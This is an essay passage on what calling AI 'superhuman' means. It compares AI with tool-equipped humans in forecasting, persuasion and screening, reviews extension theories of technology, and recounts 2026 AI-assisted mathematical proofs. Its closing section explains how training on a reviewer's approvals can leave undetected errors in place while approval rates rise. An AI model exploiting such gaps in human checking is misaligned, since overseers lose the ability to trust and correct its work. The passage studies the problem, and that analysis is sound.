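The new term still distinguishes AI from axes, as the old one did, but it can't distinguish a mail filter from the machine that Good and Bostrom had in mind, and people sometimes need to do that. Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan in Congress to prohibit superintelligence. A reader who took the word in the sense that agencies now use would think that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban mail filters too. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, predicts that the new name won't catch on for much the same reason. He points out in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* that the technology industry already uses the term in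 Bostrom's sense. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached, or are close to, what he calls "the high bar of super intelligence".

The order has done little legal damage so far, because it changes no statute and Congress can define superintelligence however it likes in a law that bans it. But the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a proper definition for Congress to consider. Arnold & Porter note that the new definition might be broader or narrower than the present one. A definition with a demanding range would give the word some meaning again and exclude nearly everything that federal agencies have been calling Super Intelligence since September.

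### How far the best systems get

The last column of the table depends on evidence, and some people close to the technology would put "yes" or nearly "yes" in it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", in a post that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Brown compares the model with the best humans, but only in some domains. Bostrom described chess programs in the same way, though Astra's domains are far broader than chess. Zvi concludes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and a definition that counts domains has to include understanding the user as one of them.

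One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gives a similar account of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Its author asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, then wrote six working games at the first attempt. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 *almost* meets it, but still has important gaps, which are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Even this standard is much lower than Bostrom's, which requires "virtually all" instead of "most" and "greatly exceeds" instead of "as good as".

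Six working games at the first attempt show what a model can do at its best. A definition also has to settle whether a model's score should be its best result or the one it can repeat. The best result is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, who needs the model to succeed only once. A hospital needs it to succeed every time, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get ten answers in a row right only about 60 percent of the time.

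Vision was one wide gap, at least in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) covers 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 questions right and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, while Claude Fable 5 got 3 right. These models predate the current generation, so their scores are a poor guide to how Astra or Fable 5.2 would do. But they show that a system can be among the best in the world at reasoning and programming while failing at something most people do without thinking.

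Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this unevenness will last. They expect AI that is far above people in some respects and below them in others, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant systems", to be much likelier than a general superintelligence. They argue that as long as machines are built differently from us, we will probably keep some strengths that the machines lack. Similarly, aircraft fly faster, higher and farther than any bird, but an airliner still can't land on a twig.

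Good and Bostrom don't need a single scale of intelligence, but the forecast that no machine will ever be ahead in virtually all domains does challenge them. That forecast is plausible, but the evidence for it is not yet strong. In February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed everyday visual scenes among the things that AI could not interpret reliably, and the results of the visual test published that July fit their view. But a gap in one year's models doesn't show that later models will have it. Some gaps could also remain without mattering, just as it doesn't matter that airliners can't land on twigs as birds do.

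They also object that the range is biased toward people. People can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and no one considers this a failure of general intelligence, so they see no reason why a machine should have to do well at the things people happen to value. If the aim is a neutral ranking of minds, they are right and there may be no answer. But Bostrom's question is whether machines could take over from people, and for that the relevant tasks are the ones people do. An employer who wants to replace an accountant with a machine will compare how well each does the accountant's work.

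An accountant whose employer is considering an AI model for the same job will use a spreadsheet, and may now use that model too. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever" but didn't specify which tools the man could use.

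## Whether AI should be compared with people who have tools

Suppose the firm hides 100 errors in a year's invoices and the AI model finds 90 of them, while the accountant finds 60 with only a pencil, 90 with her spreadsheet, and 95 with the spreadsheet and the model together. The model is far ahead of her, level with her or behind her, depending on which tools she uses. In the inequality, only *E* changes, while the machine, the task and the person stay the same.

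People who disagree about whether AI has overtaken accountants may just be making different comparisons, and which one matters depends on the decision. Comparing a model with an accountant who has no spreadsheet might interest a psychologist, but firms don't face that choice. A firm thinking of replacing its accountant with the model needs to compare the model with the accountant using her usual software. If the firm might keep her and let her use the model, it needs to compare the model alone with the two working together.

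### Forbidden to write things down

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) objects to testing either people or AI models without their tools. Researchers designed the standard tests of language models for models working alone, but recent models run code and search the web. Krakauer compares testing such a model without tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person who isn't allowed to write. He wants people tested with their usual tools as well, because he also credits most human achievement to tools rather than to changes in the brain. Like Clark and Chalmers, he concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together.

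Krakauer makes this argument at the end of a statistical study of whether AI has general intelligence in the psychologists' sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single underlying factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in the scores of 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on up to 14 tests. More than half of the possible scores were missing.

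Nineteen models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their scores, compared with about a fifth for each ability if the five were unrelated. Part of that is due to progress over time, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the figure fell to 77 percent.

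Krakauer also found that the factor had weakened. It explained 92 percent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. For the period after that, it explained 64 percent, but he had only four models, compared on four tests. He thinks that developers had begun to specialize and that models were using tools for some of their work, so their abilities no longer rose together.

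These samples are tiny. Four models and four tests are too few for a significance test, and in the larger samples Krakauer found no second factor stronger than randomly shuffled scores would produce. The best models also scored close to full marks on some of the tests, which could explain the decline, because the remaining differences between such high scores are largely noise and noise doesn't correlate with anything. The statistics therefore give little support to his point about tools, though the point is reasonable without them.

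Deciding which tools people should have is harder. Krakauer notes that language models now use language models as tools, and people do too. If the accountant is allowed to use everything she normally works with, she may be able to answer every question by asking the model she is being compared with.

### The option of copying

A person who can consult an AI can always copy its answers, so she will do at least as well as the AI if she knows when to defer and does so. Other people can easily make the AI's results worse.

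A person using an AI can score lower than the AI would alone. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A person accepts 80 of its answers and works out the other 20 questions herself, sometimes reaching the same answer as the AI. She chooses fairly well which answers to accept, since the AI is right on 95 percent of those and only 70 percent of the rest. But she gets only 40 percent of those 20 right. Together they get 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, for a total of 84, which is six fewer than the AI alone.

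The general rule is:

> team's accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases overridden × (person's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here that is 90 + 0.2 × (40 − 70) = 84. Her effect on the score depends only on the cases she takes over, so she could be good at the job in general and still lower it. Even if she notices where the AI is weak, she raises the score only if she is right more often than the AI in those cases, which in this example means more than 70 percent of the time.

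A person checking an AI's answers has less room for error on yes-or-no questions, because rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. She improves on the AI's accuracy only if it is wrong on more than half of the answers she rejects. An AI that is right nine times in ten makes few mistakes, and she has to find them without rejecting as many correct answers.

### People with AI in the laboratory

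In practice, people using AI have often scored lower than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Hedges' *g* puts different kinds of score on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about two times in three.

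But on average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). This comparison slightly exaggerates the loss, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be a bit too high, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining the two improved on both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They cite researchers who used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds,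 the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent.

For every hundred hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though they could have improved on it a lot. If the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right about 88 percent of the time, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 88 percent. In the bird task, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 95 percent, and people achieved most of the possible gain.

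In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to establish whether that works better. Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). There was a small gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though it could have been due to chance.

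Most of those experiments used AI that didn't generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The confidence intervals for this shortfall in the old and new analyses overlap, so there is no clear sign that it has grown.

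The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the researchers never tested the AI alone. Their studies can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. In the new data, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too. Results varied enormously between experiments in both analyses, so neither average reliably predicts results in a particular workplace. The newer analysis may also contain mistakes by the AI agents, whose work the authors checked by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

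### Teams in chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could use a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov later wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

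In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers at once. Without computers, they couldn't have beaten a grandmaster, but they were very good at getting their programs to look deeper into the right positions.

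People could improve on the chess programs of 2005 because those programs still had weaknesses that a person could recognize. Later programs were better than any human even on the moves that a human was most likely to question, so overriding them usually did harm. Correspondence chess still has human champions, who may use chess programs and have days to think about a move, but nearly all games at the top level end in draws. The freestyle tournament is therefore not good evidence that a person improves on current chess programs.

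### Two radiologists, or AI and usually one

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening looks like a counterexample. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the usual Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists examined the mammograms with the highest scores, and one examined the rest.

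In a cancer screening trial, radiologists with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though that difference may have been due to chance.

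Two specialists are a demanding baseline, and the right one for a hospital deciding how to run its screening program. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the AI's performance or made it worse. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the meta-analyses, in which people with AI usually beat people without it. The way the hospitals used the AI may explain part of the success. It gave an opinion that a radiologist could accept or reject, and its score also determined how many radiologists looked at each image, which let them spend more of their time on the riskiest cases.

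### Forecasting against equipped teams

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions with an unusually specific baseline. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and especially if they had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both cases, their reason was that chance limits performance.

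The AI Futures Project, which doubts that people have reached that limit, agrees that teams with tools are the strongest human forecasters. It mentions that these teams have benefited from formulas for weighting and combining many people's forecasts, and from software for building probability models. Neither tool does the forecaster's thinking, so both fit the description of "simple" tools fairly well.

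Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the most direct test of the first prediction. It gives the same questions to its Pro Forecasters and to AI bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. It compares the combined forecast of ten Pros with that of the ten best bots. The bots lost by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, they lost by 1.25.

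*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest gap as 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The Pros still did better as individuals, taking the top four places on a joint leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

The Pros count as trained humans, and combining their forecasts by formula gives them one of the simple tools. But Metaculus combined their individual forecasts during the analysis, so the results don't show how a group that argued over each question would have done. The questions also weren't all geopolitical. According to Metaculus, the spring set included questions about Tesla's deliveries and a filing by OpenAI.

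The Pros may also have had help from AI. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did so, the bots nearly tied with people using AI and might have beaten the same people working without it.

A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The AI systems had plenty of tools to help them. The leading one, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.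 The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. Even if the superforecasters used every tool available in 2024, those tools were two years out of date by the time of the comparison. The institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

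On some ForecastBench questions, entrants also received the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the entrants did worse than this price and that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Anyone who copied the price would have outscored nearly all the entrants, so AI systems also make the mistake of overriding a better forecast.

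Bots have done better in open competition. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. But Preseen's collaborator, whose own side was doing well, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches, and the bots didn't compete against a trained team.

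The prediction about forecasting has held so far. Nobody has shown AI to be meaningfully better than a trained team with simple tools, although it has gone from clearly worse to about level in little more than a year. Two seasons of near ties don't show whether trained people are close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. If they are, the bots should level off near the Pros' score; otherwise, the bots should soon pass it.

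One reason to expect the bots to pass the Pros is that some human errors come from lack of time. For a question in a recent Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board. Few human forecasters would go to that trouble, but the information was available, so missing it would have been an avoidable error. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of a forecaster's research in half an hour.

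AI still seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in 2026 thought it remained worse than top superforecasters at these. Governments often need answers to such questions most, because they want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy.

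### Persuasion by text

The evidence is less favorable to the second prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with either a person or an AI without being told which. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the other person's view on an issue in British politics. The table shows how far views moved, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

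| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | issues seven days in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | about three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about eight hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | about 16 hours of research and seven of practice in total | 9.7 |
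| AI | several models | instructions to use facts and information | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions and chose the issues themselves. Their coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be chance, and in separate analyses of each study, the AI's lead fell only from 6.0 points to 4.1. Of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

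Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so it isn't clear that readers were responding to a stronger case.

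The fourth study measured an action, donating to charity. Participants chatted with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These results count against the spirit of the prediction but don't quite test what it claimed. The prediction was about actions, but the first three studies measured opinions. Donating is an action, and it costs the giver money, but giving 21 pence to a children's charity is hardly against your self-interest if you are glad you did it. A closer test would involve talking people into something they would regret, such as giving a password to a scammer, and a university ethics committee might not approve it.

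The people also had less equipment than Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Each worked alone and had to compose every message during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the persuaders down. Since speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead, a team with a file of ready-made paragraphs might have narrowed the gap. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices and faces as they usually would, because the conversations were in text.

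The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead was now only 1.5 points, and "meaningfully outperform" may require more than that.

If the debaters had been allowed to use the AI itself, they could have matched it by passing on its messages. They would have had to paste them, because typing out one of its average-length replies at the speed they wrote would have taken more than eight minutes. If they had edited the replies, they would have risked making them worse.

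## Whether AI extends its user or acts in the user's place

A speaker with a megaphone and a debater who pastes an AI's replies into a chat are both using tools, but the speaker still does the persuading, while the AI does it for the debater. Calling AI one more extension of human ability treats the two cases alike, so it matters what "extension" means.

### Hooks, wheels and fishing nets

*Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities* (Lawson, 2017) traces the idea of tools as extensions back at least to Aristotle, who described a slave as a kind of detachable tool belonging to the master. The German philosopher Ernst Kapp gave the first detailed version in 1877. He held that people unconsciously copy their own organs when they make things: a bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of a hand becomes a bowl, and nerves become telegraph cables. He reasoned that because a tool adds to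 an organ's power, it must take its shape from that organ.

Philip Brey's *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (2000) reviews Kapp and two later writers and finds problems with each. Fishing nets, books, lighters and airplanes don't look like any part of the body. Comparing a net to webbed fingers shows little, because anything resembles anything else in some respect.

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that a tool does the same job as some part of us, with more power or speed. He made no claim about its shape. A wheel is a pair of feet in rotation, clothes do the skin's work of keeping us warm, and a radio is a long-distance ear. He expected computers to complete the series by extending consciousness. Brey's counterexample is the electric light. No human organ gives off light, so a lamp has nothing to amplify, and the same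 is true of explosives and electromagnets. A defender of McLuhan might reply that electromagnets move things, as hands do, but a description that loose would fit almost any object.

David Rothenberg, in *Hand's End* (1993), proposed that tools extend our intentions first and our faculties only second. This covers the lamp, which serves someone's intention to have light. Rothenberg also thought that technology could extend only those faculties we understand mechanically, which for him ruled out judgment and morality. Brey has trouble seeing how anyone could extend an intention, and suggests that tools instead extend the *means* by which people carry out their intentions. Someone who wants an apple ten feet up an unclimbable tree can't get it with only the body and mind they started with, but can with a ladder, a long stick or a chainsaw. The ladder extends that person's means without having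 to look like an organ or do an organ's job.

Brey's version also covers things that people can't do at all unaided. *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology* (Steinert, 2016) gives the example of wanting to propel subatomic particles, which nobody can do without an accelerator. Brey believes that his version has no counterexamples, and he may well be right, but only because it covers nearly everything that helps anyone do anything.

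### The hired expert

This account is broad enough to include other people as extensions. In Brey's example, a landlord who can't work out how many pounds of rice he needs for his fields hires an expert. The expert extends the landlord's mental abilities, and the workers who plant the rice extend his physical ones. An absolute monarch with an army of pyramid builders has perhaps the largest extension.

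On Brey's view, then, all tools extend human capabilities, including an AI system that does an accountant's whole job by itself. But the accountant it replaces extended her employer's capabilities too. If we call the AI an extension, we are saying that the employer still gets the accounts done, but not whether the AI is more like the accountant or more like her pencil.

Brey does have a narrower idea that separates the two. An artifact that amplifies a human faculty can *replace* it, as a car makes legs redundant for getting around, or *supplement* it, as clothes add to the warmth of the skin. It can also *enhance* the faculty by working with it. A telescope lets the eye see farther but does nothing without the eye. A megaphone enhances the voice in the same way, while a speech synthesizer produces speech without one. Brey thinks a calculator also works with its user, because a skilled user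 must know which operations to perform and in what order.

If "extension" means only this kind of cooperation, a machine that does the whole task does not extend the faculty it replaces. The claim that AI merely extends us, as tools always have, is then true of some uses of AI and false of others. In Brey's wide sense, the claim is true of every AI system, but every employee also extends their employer in that sense.

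### Door closers, thermostats and autopilots

Machines that replace people are much older than AI, however. Brey borrows an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a hotel owner wants the front door kept shut. She can shut it herself, train her guests to do it, hire a porter or install an automatic door closer. The porter and the door closer both do the job in her place.

People buy thermostats and autopilots because they work while their users attend to something else, unlike a telescope, which works together with its user's eyesight. In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The owner sets it to 20 degrees and can then go to bed. An autopilot compares the aircraft's heading and altitude with the ones the pilot has set, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference.

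Thermostats and autopilots also work alone, so AI is more likely to differ from them in how much the user's instruction leaves open. A thermostat can turn the heating on or off, and anyone who knows the setting and the temperature can predict which it will do. An autopilot makes finer adjustments, but engineers wrote the rule connecting each error to its correction before takeoff. Given the instrument readings and enough time, they could calculate every movement by hand.

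In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents worked largely by themselves for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking each other's work and proving the statements. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the finished project is 13 million lines long. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had an existing proof to work from, but nobody told them how to break it into pieces that Lean would accept.

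For decades, chess programs have also chosen moves that their programmers couldn't foresee. But a chess program picks from a few dozen legal moves each turn on a fixed board, while the Fermat agents had to decide what was worth proving.

### Hammers and collaborators

In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, the computer scientist Advait Sarkar (2023) argues that AI is a tool. He points out that nobody speaks of a carpenter–hammer or surgeon–scalpel collaboration. His main concern is who gets the credit. With ordinary software, the programmer gets credit for the program and the user for whatever they make with it. AI involves a third group, the people who label the examples it learns from. He cites *Time* magazine's finding that Kenyan workers earning less than two dollars an hour trained the toxic-text filters ChatGPT relied on. He thinks that calling AI a collaborator gives the labelers'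 credit to a machine. He compares AI to the automat, a restaurant where customers got their meals from a wall of coin-operated machines while the cooks worked out of sight behind it.

The complaint about credit is a good one, but we can credit the people behind an AI without calling it a "tool". A film's credits can list hundreds of people, whatever we call the film. The complaint also doesn't settle who chose the steps. Even if everything Claude can do came from people in one way or another, Claude could still have chosen the steps, just as we say a mathematician found a proof although her skills came from teachers and books.

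Sarkar also argues that AI doesn't behave in all important respects as a human collaborator would. That is probably still true, but AI could be something other than a collaborator or a tool. A sheepdog doesn't behave as a human collaborator would either, and shepherds don't think of it as a tool.

Sarkar allowed that some systems can learn with much less human labeling. A program can learn a game by playing it, because the score shows how well it is doing, but he thought such automatic feedback was available only in highly constrained settings. Lean can provide it for much of mathematics by checking immediately whether a proof works. Even there, Sarkar could point to how much the machines rely on human work. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* quotes a number theorist as saying that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

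People who call such systems agents usually mean only that the system pursues a goal by choosing its own steps based on what it finds along the way. This doesn't require feelings or a self. Some of the best evidence comes from work that nobody requested, which a calculator never produces. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't resolve it, but came back with a different result, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

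Whether people choose the steps seems a better test of whether an AI is a tool than whether they set the goal and can switch the machine off. Employers usually set the goals and can dismiss their employees, but employees are not tools. The test gives different answers for the same model, since Claude can spend eleven days on Fermat and then correct somebody's spelling. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much people decided in a particular piece of work than to ask what AI is.

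### Four results, by human share

Four mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 are useful here, because we know roughly who did what.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes him as saying that he "guided us to the right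 situation" and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could have discovered alone. It is hard to know whether that was true here. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. Claude had failed at the problem earlier in the year without his plan, but he was probably also working with a newer version this time, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Brey would count the horse as an extension of the jockey, although a horse can also refuse to do what its rider wants.

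The second result concerns minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, given the cost of each link. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically by GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. Researchers gain little by giving away credit for solving a famous problem, so there is no reason to doubt them.

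Humans contributed more to the third result, which was on a related problem. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about choosing a tree so that its busiest link carries as little traffic as possible. Claude Opus 5.5 found the initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The human authors, who had been discussing the problem for a couple of years, simplified how the algorithm divides the network, replaced one of its subroutines, connected the hardness result to earlier research and wrote the paper.

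The fourth result is Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. There are faster methods, but the exponential time hypothesis held that they could go only so far:

> steps needed in the worst case ≥ 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* greater than zero

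If *c* were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would at least double the work, whatever the method. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* satisfies it. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input.

| Result | What people did before the main idea | Where the main idea came from | What people did afterwards |
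|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | chose the approach | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude well ahead by the end | ran the checks, and are still working out an explanation |
| Spanning tree congestion | discussed the problem for years | Claude, in a first version | simplified it, verified it and wrote the paper |
| Minimum spanning trees | very little | GPT-6.2 Astra | verified, simplified and clarified it |
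| 3-SAT, core algorithm | nothing that guided the search | Claude | organized an independent review |

The Riemann proof fits the narrow sense of extension fairly well. Alpöge's judgment and Claude's work went into the same argument, rather as an eye and a telescope contribute to the same observation. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't fit, because the people who built the model and those whose published research it learned from contributed to the algorithm roughly as teachers contribute to a theorem their student proves.

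This matters for the argument from tools. For things like axes, that argument needs a rule that credits the tool with what its user achieves. The 3-SAT search had no user in that sense, so Claude can get the credit without the rule. A PC that multiplies alone doesn't need the rule either, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance.

### When there is no expert to ask

Alignment researchers have a practical reason for calling some systems "superhuman". People correct AI systems largely by rating their output as good or bad, and those ratings stop being informative when the work is beyond the people rating it.

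Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers from an AI system, 10 of them wrong. She accepts every right answer and catches nine of the wrong ones, so about 1 percent of the answers she accepts are wrong. On harder material, she catches only two of the 10, and about 8 percent of what she accepts is wrong. If engineers then train the system to produce more of what she accepts, they will tend to remove the kinds of mistake she notices and leave the kinds she doesn't. Her approval rate will rise, and the system will seem to her to be improving.

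None of this requires an especially capable machine. Someone who can't read Japanese can't check even a mediocre translation into it, but they can ask someone who does. Alignment researchers need the word "superhuman" for cases where no expert can check the machine's work. In this usage, the machine is compared with the people who judge its work, who may not be the people who could do it.

Judging a result is often much easier than producing it. A sudoku takes half an hour to solve and a minute to check. AlphaGo played better Go than anyone alive, but any club player could see that it had won. So a system can far exceed people at a task and still produce results they can judge. A calculator, for example, multiplies faster than its owner, who can still check the answer with a pencil or another calculator.

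### Seventeen million lines

A version of the argument from tools, based on the pencil example, applies to oversight. People may be unable to judge superhuman work unaided, but hardly anyone has to. If tools have always extended what we can do, perhaps they can also let us check work we couldn't judge alone.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann proof. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to finish. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct.

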